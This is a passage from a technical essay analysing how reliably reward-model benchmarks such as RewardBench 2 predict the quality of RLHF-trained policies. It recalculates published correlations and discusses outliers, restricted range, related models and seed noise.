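These correlations rest on seven policies. The paper's table of results gives average scores for six, and the correlation analysis adds a seventh, trained with RRM-32B. Its average score, inferred from the published correlations, is about 54.8, while the others range from 57.6 to 61.7. Using that value reproduces five of the six correlations in the table, but gives 0.89 instead of the printed 0.924 for the fidelity score on RewardBench 2.

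For HelpSteer3, the interval for fidelity runs from 0.68 to 0.99, which is clearly above zero. The interval for label accuracy runs from −0.53 to 0.88. Because that range includes strong correlations such as 0.8, the result is too imprecise to support the paper's conclusion that accuracy has weak predictive power.

The two intervals overlap between 0.68 and 0.88, but overlap is the wrong way to judge whether one score predicts better than the other, because both correlations use the same seven policies. If one policy happened to turn out better than the quality of its reward model would predict, the error would affect both correlations, and part of it might cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. How much cancels depends on how strongly the two benchmark scores correlate with each other, so a proper test has to include that correlation too.

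Williams's test does this. Call the two correlations with policy quality r₁ and r₂, their average r̄, and the correlation between the two benchmark scores r₁₂. Then:

t = (r₁ − r₂) · √[ (n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / (2D(n − 1)/(n − 3) + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³) ]

D = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2 · r₁ · r₂ · r₁₂

The result follows a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. A related test by James Steiger compares the correlations after applying Fisher's z-transformation.

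Label accuracy and fidelity on HelpSteer3 correlate at only 0.26 across the seven reward models. Putting the three correlations into the formula gives t = 2.47, below the 2.78 needed for significance at the 5% level with four degrees of freedom. The p-value is about 0.07, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the two scores were equally good predictors. On Frick and colleagues' preference data, the gap is wider and the p-value is about 0.03.

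This is moderate evidence that fidelity is the better predictor, much weaker than the gap between 0.947 and 0.366 suggests. The three sets of preference data don't strengthen it much, because the policies are the same each time. The policy trained against RRM-32B also has a large influence on all of these correlations, and neither Williams's test nor Fisher's interval works well when one policy has that much influence.

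The same test applies to Frick and colleagues' finding that accuracy predicts policy quality better than their other metrics. One of those metrics compares how a reward model ranks 20 existing language models with how people rank them. Its correlation with the human votes on the trained policies, recalculated from the published scores, is −0.05, compared with 0.71 for accuracy. Even that difference has a p-value of about 0.08, before correcting for the number of metrics tried. Nine reward models are therefore too few to reliably distinguish a good metric from one that appears to be worthless.

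### Ninety pairs from ten reward models

Studies can limit the cost of training by getting more comparisons out of each policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) obtained 90 comparisons from ten reward models. They fine-tuned all ten from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then used each reward model to train one policy with PPO and to run best-of-n.

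In their design, each of the ten reward models takes a turn as the gold reward, standing in for true human preference, while the other nine serve as imperfect proxies for it. Ten gold rewards with nine proxies each make 90 pairs. For every pair, the researchers measured how often the proxy agrees with the gold reward about which of two responses is better. They also measured how much of the possible improvement survives when the policy trains against the proxy:

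(gold reward of proxy-trained policy − gold reward of starting policy) / (gold reward of gold-trained policy − gold reward of starting policy)

If the starting policy scores 0 on the gold reward, the policy trained on the gold reward scores 2, and the policy trained on the proxy scores 1.5, the ratio is 1.5/2, or 0.75. Across the 90 pairs, the Spearman correlation between agreement and this ratio was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO. Wen and colleagues describe the relationship as positive but weak, and note that proxies with similar accuracy led to quite different policies.

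The 90 pairs are not independent observations. Reward model A agrees with B exactly as often as B agrees with A, so there are only 45 distinct accuracy values. The ratio does depend on the order of the pair, but all 90 ratios come from the same ten trained policies. Each policy appears in nine pairs as the proxy-trained one and in another nine as the gold-trained one, so a single bad PPO run would move 18 of the 90 points.

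The researchers flipped the labels so that the share on which two training sets disagree equals the difference between their noise levels, which makes the points even less independent. The ten reward models therefore fall roughly in order from clean to noisy, and how much two of them agree depends largely on how far apart they are in that order.

Treating the 90 pairs as independent gives an interval of 0.46 to 0.73 for the PPO correlation, while counting only the ten reward models gives −0.03 to 0.90. For best-of-n, the corresponding intervals are 0.65 to 0.83 and 0.23 to 0.94. The right interval probably lies between these extremes, because rotating the gold reward adds information that a study with one fixed gold reward would lack. Finding it would require a method that treats the reward model as the unit of analysis, such as randomly reassigning the ten policies among the ten reward models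 and recalculating the correlation each time.

Wen and colleagues attach error margins to many of their other correlations. For example, the PPO correlation was 0.580 ± 0.037 when they replaced the benchmark's responses with ones written by Mistral-7B. They calculated these margins from how much the correlation varied across 64 different sets of test responses. The ten reward models and their policies stayed the same throughout, so the margins leave out the larger source of uncertainty.

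A second set of results in the same paper gives some idea of its size. To study the effect of the KL penalty, the researchers repeated the analysis on the same ten reward models at several penalty strengths, including zero, which the main experiment used. At zero, the PPO Spearman correlation was 0.484, compared with 0.610 in the main experiment, and the Pearson correlation was 0.698, compared with 0.640. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which could come from new PPO runs or from a change in how the researchers evaluated the policies. The Spearman correlation moved by 0.13 with the same reward models and the same stated penalty, more than three times the margin of 0.037.

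## How the choice of reward models sets the correlation

Confidence intervals are calculated as if the reward models were a random sample, but researchers pick them deliberately, and a different choice can change the correlation more than the interval suggests. The PPO experiment in *RewardBench 2* is the best published case for studying this effect because the paper reports the benchmark score and the policy score for all 17 reward models.

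### Seventeen reward models in three groups

The starting policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It averaged 54.1 on the nine tests before PPO. A related model, trained with DPO on the preference data that the reward models also used, averaged 60.3.

Nine of the reward models were good and came from the policy's own lineage. They started from a Tulu model and were trained on the Tulu preference data, in some cases with a second dataset, Skywork, added. Three more also started from Tulu, but the researchers flipped preference labels in the training data to make them bad. The last five were good but fitted the policy less well. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat model, and two started from Tulu but were trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO.

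| No. | Built on | Preference data | Benchmark score | Policy score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tulu RL | Both | 68.5 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Tulu SFT | Both | 68.0 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Tulu RL | Both | 64.9 | 59.9 |
| 4 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| 5 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 60.1 |
| 6 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 59.6 |
| 7 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| 8 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 60.7 |
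| 9 | Tulu SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| 10 | Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| 11 | Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped | 22.1 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Tulu SFT | Tulu, flipped | 6.1 | 38.0 |
| 13 | Llama Instruct | Both | 72.6 | 54.5 |
| 14 | Llama Instruct | Both | 72.1 | 55.8 |
| 15 | Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 56.4 |
| 16 | Tulu SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 57.0 |
| 17 | Tulu SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 58.5 |

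Each policy score is for the best checkpoint the researchers found. The correlations below are new calculations from these scores, except where the text credits a source.

Pearson r is calculated as in the earlier worked example. The average benchmark score is 56.6 and the average policy score is 57.1, and the 17 products of the differences from these averages add up to 1,118. The squared benchmark differences add up to 5,256 and the squared policy differences to 464, so r = 1,118 / √(5,256 × 464) ≈ 0.72. The same calculation on smaller sets gives very different values of r.

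| Reward models included | Number | Pearson r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| All except no. 12 | 16 | 0.21 | −0.32 to 0.64 |
| All except the three with flipped labels | 14 | −0.72 | −0.91 to −0.31 |
| The nine good models from the policy's lineage | 9 | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |

The interval for the correlation is entirely above zero for the full set of 17 reward models and entirely below zero for the 14 good ones. Two researchers could therefore have reported significant correlations of opposite sign, even though every policy in the smaller study would also be in the larger one.

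### One very bad reward model

Reward model 12 accounts for most of the positive correlation. Its benchmark score is 50.5 points below average and its policy score is 19.1 points below, so the product of the two deviations is about 966, or 86% of the total of 1,118. A point far from the rest on both scores can set the slope of the fitted line almost alone, an effect statisticians call leverage.

The other 16 reward models have little influence on r as long as this one is included. The nine good same-lineage models alone have a correlation of −0.26, and adding this one raises it to 0.95.

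A rank correlation is less distorted by large gaps because it ignores their size. The Spearman correlation for all 17 is −0.04. A reader given only the Pearson figure would think the benchmark predicted policy quality well, but one given only the Spearman figure would think it was useless.

Neither conclusion is right. Reward model 12 scored 6.1 on the benchmark, which means it picks the correct response far less often than random guessing would, and training against it lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. The benchmark correctly identified a very bad reward model, but that one result is almost no help in choosing among the others.

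### Two groups that do not belong on one line

Removing all three flipped-label models turns the correlation strongly negative because the remaining 14 models mix two groups. The nine good same-lineage models average 60.6 on the benchmark and 60.1 after PPO, while the other five average 69.4 on the benchmark and 56.4 after PPO. About 83% of the negative covariance comes from the gap between the group averages, and 17% from differences within the groups.

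Reward model 13 is the clearest case. It has the highest benchmark score of the 17, but its policy ended up 0.4 points better than the starting policy. It also had the best best-of-n result of the 17, which shows that it was not generally bad at scoring responses. When best-of-n replaces PPO as the outcome, the correlation with the benchmark is 0.91 for all 17 reward models and still 0.65 for the 14 good ones, so the problem with the five was specific to PPO.

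Malik and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy's training. They found that performance drops when the reward model and the policy start from different models, or when the reward model's training prompts differ from the PPO prompts. The first mismatch does more harm, and the gap persisted at a second KL coefficient. Another experiment in the paper suggests a possible mechanism. Reward models scored responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and they tended to rank text from their own base model higher than other reward models did.

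The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the stronger effect comes from three reward models built on a single base model and tested on one policy. Training a Llama Instruct policy against the same reward models would be a good test, because the Llama-based ones should then have the advantage. Dou and colleagues' results suggest the rule has exceptions, since their InternLM-based reward models trained Llama and Qwen policies successfully.

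The abstract of *RewardBench 2* describes the benchmark as highly correlated with downstream performance, but the paper's conclusions about PPO are more cautious. Malik and colleagues say that the benchmark gives a rough signal for low-scoring reward models and that policy quality levels off as scores rise further. They say a good benchmark score is necessary for successful RLHF but does not guarantee it. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a base model that matches the policy, instead of downloading the top model on the leaderboard. The recalculated correlations support all of these claims except that the correlation is high.

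### A narrow range of scores

None of the nine good same-lineage models is an extreme outlier or mismatched with the policy. Their correlation of −0.26 is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A low correlation is expected in any group of similar reward models, and the size of the drop can be calculated.

Suppose policy quality rises in a straight line with benchmark score, plus some unrelated noise. In the full population, benchmark scores explain a share r² of the variance in quality, and noise makes up the remaining 1 − r². Now a researcher keeps only reward models within a narrow band of benchmark scores, which multiplies the standard deviation of those scores by u. The explained variance shrinks to r²u², but the noise stays the same. The correlation in the narrow group is therefore:

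r(narrow) = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is 0.7 in the full population and the chosen group has a quarter of the spread, the correlation within the group is 0.175 / √(0.51 + 0.031), or about 0.24. The benchmark is as good as before, but reward models this similar are harder to rank. A researcher would need about 136 of them to detect a correlation that small with 80% power.

This formula doesn't fully account for the result in *RewardBench 2*. The 12 reward models from the policy's lineage, good and bad together, have a correlation of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 19.2 benchmark points. The nine good ones have a standard deviation of 5.9, so u is 0.31 and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.51. If that were the true value, a sample of nine reward models would have a correlation as low as the observed −0.26 only about 2% of the time.

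The more likely explanation is that the relationship isn't linear. The nine reward models' benchmark scores range from 49.8 to 68.5, but their policies all score between 59.5 and 60.7. Past a certain point, better reward models apparently stopped producing better policies, at least on these tests. If the differences of about a point between policies are mostly training noise, no benchmark could predict them.

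### Why top models can make a benchmark look bad

Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and human votes. Restricted range could help explain it, because they chose their nine reward models from among RewardBench's high scorers. They rightly describe the correlation as a finding about top models.

The comparison with the paper's own benchmark, which correlated positively, is somewhat unfair to RewardBench, because selecting reward models by their RewardBench scores narrows the range of those scores most. Scores on the new benchmark narrow only to the extent that the two benchmarks agree. If RewardBench had a correlation of 0.7 across all reward models and the nine models' RewardBench scores had a quarter of the full spread, the expected correlation would be 0.24, as above. A study of nine models would then produce a negative correlation about 28% of the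 time.

Restricted range can't reverse the sign of the correlation by itself, though, so a truly negative relationship would need another cause. One possible cause is that developers had tuned their reward models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of the benchmark agree less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, and they suggest such tuning as a possible reason.

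Mixed groups could also explain the negative correlation. The data from *RewardBench 2* include scores on the original RewardBench, which correlate with PPO results at +0.81 for all 17 reward models but −0.81 for the 14 good ones. So the original RewardBench also had a negative correlation in a second set of strong reward models, and the mismatched group explains much of the negative correlation in that set.

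Frick and colleagues used a similarly mixed set. Their policy was a Llama model, and five of the nine reward models were built on Llama. The policies trained with those five averaged 1198 in the human votes, against 1180.5 for the other four. Of the 126 ways to divide the nine into groups of five and four, ten give the group of five a lead at least that large. This is weak evidence of a lineage effect. DPO may also be less sensitive to lineage than PPO, because in DPO the reward model scores only a fixed set of responses.

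### Related reward models count for less

Reward models from the same family are not independent evidence, because they tend to get similar benchmark scores and produce similar policies. An approximate formula estimates how many independent reward models a sample is worth, a number that the earlier intervals simply assumed:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · c₁ · c₂)

The typical family size, m, is the sum of the squared family sizes divided by n. The term c₁ is the share of the variance in benchmark scores that lies between families, and c₂ is the same share for policy quality. They are multiplied because each reward model contributes to the correlation through the product of its differences from the mean on the two measures, and relatives contribute similar products only if they resemble each other on both. Relatives count as independent reward models if either share is zero, and each extra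 relative adds no information if both shares are 1.

The 14 good reward models in *RewardBench 2* fall into six families by base model and training data, with 6, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 members. Models in the largest family differ only in learning rate, number of passes through the data and random seed. The family sizes give an m of 50/14, or about 3.6. Estimated from the table, c₁ is about 0.78 and c₂ about 0.92. The effective number is then 14 / (1 + 2.57 × 0.72), or about 4.9.

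With so few independent reward models, the interval for the correlation of −0.72 widens from [−0.91, −0.31] to [−0.98, 0.47], which includes zero. Fisher's method is very rough with so few models, but the negative correlation clearly appears significant only when closely related reward models are counted as separate evidence. All 17 reward models also descend from Llama 3.1 8B, so they offer little evidence about reward models built on other pretrained models.

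Adding more families would raise the effective number but also bring back the problem of mixed groups, because some families will suit the policy better than others. A study with several reward models in each of several families can at least calculate the correlation separately within and between families.

### The same problem in machine translation

Researchers who evaluate machine translation ran into these difficulties years earlier. They score translation systems with automatic metrics and check the metrics against human ratings. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared metrics every year since 2008, typically with 10 to 15 systems for each language pair. The metric corresponds to the reward model benchmark, and the translation systems to the reward models.

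Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the 2019 results and found that a few unusually bad systems had inflated many of the correlations. For English to German, the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across all 22 systems, but −0.01 without the two outliers. BLEU, the field's standard metric, counts word sequences shared with a human translation. Removing outliers lowered its correlation from 0.85 to 0.58 for English to Kazakh.

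They also showed that correlations are unstable among small sets of similar systems. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 for those ranked first to fourth.

Mathur and colleagues proposed identifying outliers with a rule based on medians, which extreme values barely affect. The rule measures how far each system's human score is from the median score, then multiplies the median of those distances by 1.483 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. A system is an outlier if its distance from the median score is more than 2.5 times the result.

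The rule can hide a benchmark's mistakes, as it does when applied to the 17 policy scores in *RewardBench 2*. The median is 59.5 and the unit is 1.48, so the cutoff is 3.7 points from the median. The rule removes reward models 11 and 12, which had flipped labels, but it also removes number 13, the Llama-based model with the highest benchmark score. That score was one of the benchmark's worst mistakes. Number 14 narrowly stays in, and the correlation for the remaining 14 reward models is −0.15.

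Mathur and colleagues saw the same risk in their own data. For English to Russian translation, the metric YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a poor system, which produced a correlation of −0.77. Removing that system raised the correlation to 0.13, but it also removed real evidence against the metric. They therefore warned against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

WMT adopted part of this advice the same year. Mathur, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, report correlations with and without outliers for 208 systems in 18 language pairs. They override the cutoff by hand for some systems close to it. They also note that metrics have an easier task when systems vary widely in quality, while systems of nearly equal quality are hard even for people to rank.

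*To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) moves away from correlation and compares systems two at a time, which is closer to how developers use metrics. It uses pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the metric and the human ratings agree on the better system. A single outlier among 17 systems can affect only 16 of the 136 pairs. In *RewardBench 2*, excluding two ties, the benchmark picks the reward model with the better policy in 59 of 134 pairs, or 44%. This is slightly below the 50% expected by chance, even though the Pearson correlation is 0.72.

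Pearson correlation still made up part of the official score in 2023, though *GEMBA-MQM* (2023) objected that it is fragile with as few as 12 systems and that outliers distort it. Soft pairwise accuracy, a later refinement of pairwise accuracy, also accounts for how confidently each pair of systems can be ranked from the metric and from the human ratings. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) found it more stable than ordinary pairwise accuracy when the number of systems changes.

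Even with a better statistic, the choice of systems still affects the correlation. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) examines two parts of translation quality, adequacy (whether the meaning survives) and fluency. In the WMT data, systems differ more in adequacy, and ranking them by adequacy alone agrees with the overall human ranking on 96% of pairs, compared with 76% for fluency. Among artificial systems that the researchers built to differ mainly in fluency, the figures were 62% for adequacy and 82% for fluency. A metric that favours fluency would therefore look much better on the artificial systems than on the WMT systems. A reward model benchmark focused on safety could similarly look good or bad depending on whether the chosen reward models differ mainly in safety or in mathematics.

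The outlier problem also occurs in robotics research. In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies inside seven learned simulators, using several kinds of reward. Across the seven simulators, policy success rates under two of these rewards had a correlation of 0.77. Including two baselines, whose scores were the same for both rewards by construction, raised it to 0.92. Jin and colleagues report both figures and treat 0.77 as the main result.

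### When to include deliberately bad reward models

The case for including bad reward models is that a benchmark should detect failure. A labelling error or a poor learning rate could ruin a reward model, and training against it could leave the policy worse than before. A study that includes only strong reward models can't show whether the benchmark would detect such a model. Frick and colleagues had a readily available candidate in NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that averaged 46% on their benchmark's pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, but they did not train a policy against it.

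When one reward model has flipped labels and the other doesn't, *RewardBench 2* scores the one with the better policy higher in 39 of 41 pairs. Among the nine good same-lineage models, it does so in 13 of 35. A single correlation over all 17 models combines these two results, but a developer choosing between good reward models needs only the second. A study can report the two separately, and recalculate the correlation without each reward model in turn, without training more policies.

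Bad reward models also do little to show which benchmark is best. Malik and colleagues scored the same 17 reward models on four other sets of preference data, including the original RewardBench and both parts of Frick and colleagues' benchmark. All four rank model 12 last and model 11 second to last, as *RewardBench 2* does.

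## How much results vary between seeds and hyperparameter settings

In *RewardBench 2*, the nine good reward models from the policy's own lineage produced policies that scored within 1.2 points of one another. Whether those gaps reflect the reward models depends on how much a policy's score would change if only the training seed changed. The larger that change, the weaker the expected correlation between even a perfect benchmark and the policies' scores.

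### Splitting the variance

The measured quality of a policy, y, is a sum of four parts:

y = μ + m + s + e

The average over all policies is μ. The reward model's effect, m, is how far from that average its policies would land over an unlimited number of training runs. The luck of the particular run is s, and the evaluation error is e. If the last three are independent, their variances add up, and reliability is the reward models' share of the total:

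reliability = V(model) / (V(model) + V(seed) + V(evaluation))

Repeated runs make it possible to estimate the parts. The invented figures below give three runs for each of four reward models.

| Reward model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Variance across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 52 | 54 | 52 | 4 |
| B | 54 | 55 | 56 | 55 | 1 |
| C | 53 | 56 | 59 | 56 | 9 |
| D | 55 | 57 | 59 | 57 | 4 |

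The variance across runs averages 4.5, which estimates the seed and evaluation noise together. The four averages have a variance of 4.67, but this includes a third of that noise variance, or 1.5. Subtracting it leaves 3.17 for V(model). The reliability of a single run is 3.17 / (3.17 + 4.5), or 0.41, so noise would make up more than half the variance in a study with one run per reward model. To separate seed noise from evaluation noise, a researcher would also have to grade the same policies again on new prompts.

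With only one run per reward model, researchers can't tell whether a difference of a few points between policies comes from the quality of the reward models or from noise in training.

### How noise weakens a correlation

Let x be the benchmark score. The correlation of interest is between x and m, but a study can only correlate x with y. Noise in training and evaluation has nothing to do with the benchmark score, so the covariance of x with y is the same as its covariance with m. The standard deviation of y is larger, though, by a factor of 1/√reliability. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so:

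observed r = true r × √reliability

Statisticians call this attenuation. A true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.57 on average when reliability is 0.5. The last column of the table gives the results of Fisher's method for a study with nine reward models.

| Reliability | Expected r if the true r is 0.8 | Power with nine reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 77% |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 68% |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 51% |
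| 0.5 | 0.57 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 10% |

At a reliability of 0.5, a study needs about 22 reward models for 80% power instead of about 10.

Noise in the benchmark score weakens the correlation in the same way, but this noise is usually small. *RewardBench 2* gives its six subject areas equal weight, although one has only 102 prompts and another 160, so the standard error of the overall score is about 1.3 points. The benchmark scores of the nine good same-lineage models have a standard deviation of 5.9 points, so the reliability of these scores is roughly 0.95.

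Dividing an observed correlation by √reliability estimates the true correlation, but the confidence interval must be divided by the same number, which widens it. The correction also requires a good estimate of reliability, which takes repeated runs. Noise lowers the observed correlation on average across many studies, but it can raise the correlation in a single small study.

### Measured differences between seeds

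Reinforcement learning researchers knew that results vary between seeds before RLHF became common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) split ten runs with identical settings into two groups of five and found that the groups' average results differed significantly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) argued that comparisons based on a handful of runs should include intervals that reflect the variation between runs.

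Several papers measured seed noise in language models. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SD-Search*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to query a search engine while answering questions. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that drops the critic and instead compares each response with the average of a group sampled for the same prompt. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, used reinforcement learning with a reward for passing tests to train models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to write programs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, taught models to reason in Greek through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers.

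| Study | Training | Seeds | Measure | Seed SD in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | GRPO, 3B | 5 | Exact answers, average of seven tests | 0.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 32B | 3 | Programming problems solved | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 7B | 3 | Programming problems solved | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | Average score on a Greek test | 4.4 |

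These estimates are rough. With five seeds, the 95% interval for a standard deviation is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and with three it is 0.5 to 6.3 times. Better estimates require more seeds, and each additional run can take a lot of compute. One of the 32-billion-parameter runs in which the model reasons before writing a program used 256 GPUs for about 44 hours, or more than 11,000 GPU-hours.

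Averaging over many tests removes less seed noise than it would if the noise on each test were independent. For the main method that Ma and colleagues tested, the seed SD ranged from 0.7 to 2.6 points across seven tests, and was highest on a test with only 125 questions. With independent noise, the average would have a seed SD of 0.54, but the measured value was 0.8. The two other systems they retrained had a similar excess. A run that scores well on one test apparently tends to score well on the others too, so adding more tests to the average would not cancel that part of the noise.

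How reliably a study can distinguish two rewards also depends on what it measures. Zheng and colleagues varied how strictly the reward tested a program's speed. The larger model solved 61.7% of problems under a lenient version and 61.6% under a strict one, a difference well within seed noise. But on the hard problems, 17.3% of programs exceeded the time or memory limit under the lenient reward and 8.7% under the strict one, a gap much larger than the seed SDs of 1.3 and 0.9. A researcher who looked only at the share of problems solved would conclude that the two rewards had the same effect.

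Seed noise can be large and lopsided. The three runs by Kirouane and Petrocheilos scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and the low run failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. They put the error from having a limited number of test questions at ±3.4 points and describe the variation from training as roughly twice as large. All three runs still reasoned in Greek. In a validation study, one collapsed run trained with a good reward model would create the kind of outlier that can dominate a Pearson correlation.

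None of these measurements used a reward model trained on preferences. Such a model could increase seed noise, because some runs may find a flaw in it and end up far from the runs that don't. It could also reduce seed noise, because a learned reward gives partial credit, while a correctness test often gives only a pass or a fail. The image-editing study mentioned earlier did use a learned reward, but its scale doesn't translate to language benchmarks.

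Results also vary with the reward model's own seed. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared reward models that differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning or for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of general text. The reward models performed similarly on ordinary test data but gave very different rewards once a policy had trained against one of them and its responses had moved away from that data. Combining reward models with different pretraining seeds protected better against overoptimization than combining ones that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, which suggests that reward models with different pretraining seeds make more varied mistakes.

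How to count this variation depends on whether a developer plans to download a particular reward model or copy its recipe. The downloaded model includes the effect of its seed, so that effect belongs in V(model). Copying the recipe, as Malik and colleagues recommend, means training with a new seed, so the effect of the original seed is noise.

The two pairs of reward models with matching recipes in *RewardBench 2* allow a rough estimate of both kinds of noise together. The policies trained with them differed by 0.8 points in one pair and 1.3 in the other. The difference between two equally noisy scores has twice the variance of one score, so the estimated variance is (0.8² + 1.3²) / 4, or 0.58, and the standard deviation is 0.76 points. This is close to the figures for the smaller models in the table above, but with only two pairs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.4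 to 4.8 points. The estimate also assumes that the models in each pair differ only by chance.

### What published error bars leave out

An error bar covers only the source of variation that the researchers resampled or repeated. The intervals that Frick and colleagues give for the human-vote scores of their nine trained policies imply a standard error of about 4.7 points. The nine scores have a standard deviation of 17.4, so voting error makes up about 7% of their variance (22 of 304). With unlimited votes, the expected correlation would rise only from 0.77 to 0.80.

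The other 93% of the variance mixes real differences between reward models with training noise, and the two cannot be separated with only one DPO run per reward model. Frick and colleagues state that, apart from noise, the differences in human preference depend only on the choice of reward model. But reliability would be 0.84 with a seed SD of 5 points and only 0.60 with a seed SD of 10. At 0.60, even a perfect benchmark would be expected to show a correlation of only 0.77, the same as the published headline figure. A seed SD of 10 is plausible, since a 10-point lead on this scale means winning about 51.4% of votes instead of 50%.

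DPO results may well vary less between seeds than PPO results, since DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and the seed mainly changes their order. Using the same pool of candidate responses also makes the comparison fairer, but a different reward model could still do best with a new pool, and the intervals don't account for that either.

A more recent example is *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026). A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A judge model decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Xie and colleagues wanted to know whether small judges that need little compute could replace large ones, so they trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against each of five judges. Four were probes, which are small classifiers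 that read a language model's internal activations, and the fifth was a language model that wrote out its verdicts.

The researchers also measured how well each judge agreed with reference labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so this was in effect a small validation study. The agreement score below is macro-F1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and gives equal weight to performance on the criteria a response meets and the criteria it fails.

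| Judge | Agreement with reference labels | Policy score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| Probe, 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| Probe, 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| Probe, 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| Written verdicts, 8B | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

The policy trained with the most accurate judge was the worst of the five. Across the five policies, the correlation between agreement and policy score is −0.23, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.82.

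Xie and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the 100 test prompts, so the intervals show how much each trained policy's score might change on other prompts. They don't show how much it might change if the researchers trained the policy again, because every run used seed 42. The standard error from the choice of prompts is about 0.036, and the five policies' scores have a standard deviation of 0.050. If this error were independent for each policy, it could account for about half the variance in scores. The true share is probably lower, because all five policies answered the same prompts and some of the error cancels out in comparisons.

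Seed noise would add to this. The paper's main comparison is between the 1.7B probe and the larger judge that writes verdicts, whose policies differ by 0.049. If the seed SD were 0.03, the difference between two runs would have an SD of 0.042 from seed noise alone, so a second run could easily reverse the finding that the smaller judge trained a better policy. The probe's speed advantage doesn't depend on such a small gap, since the larger judge took more than ten times as long to compute the rewards. Neither does the improvement over the untrained policy, which scored 0.232.

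The 8B probe's poor result has a plausible explanation other than luck. In a sample of eight groups of responses from late in training, this judge gave nearly the same very high reward to every response in a group, which left GRPO little to learn from. The gap between the policy trained with this judge and the best policy, 0.137, is also fairly large. But a run that went badly for some other reason could also have produced responses that the judge scored almost identically. Repeating the run with two or three seeds would help to distinguish these explanations.

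### The narrow spread in RewardBench 2

The policy scores of the nine good same-lineage reward models in *RewardBench 2* have a standard deviation (SD) of 0.39 points. Noise alone could have produced this spread, since it is half the seed SD that Ma and colleagues measured on their average of seven tests, and about half the 0.76 estimated from the matching pairs.

The table gives the reliability of the PPO scores for different sets of reward models, assuming that seed and evaluation noise have a combined standard deviation of 0.3 or 0.76 points.

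| Reward models | SD of policy scores | Reliability if noise SD is 0.3 | Reliability if noise SD is 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 5.4 | over 0.99 | 0.98 |
| The 14 good ones | 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| The nine good same-lineage ones | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0 |

The same training procedure and nine tests can thus very reliably tell a ruined reward model from a sound one, but may be useless for ranking the sound ones. When reliability is close to zero, the expected correlation is close to zero for any benchmark. The correlation of −0.26 among these nine reward models is therefore almost no evidence against *RewardBench 2*.

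A noise SD of 0.76 is probably too high for this group. With that much noise, nine equally good reward models would produce a spread of 0.39 or less only about 2% of the time. One of the two matching pairs belongs to this group, and the noise SD estimated from that pair alone is 0.57, which would produce a spread that small about 13% of the time. Even a noise SD of 0.4 would be enough to account for the whole spread.

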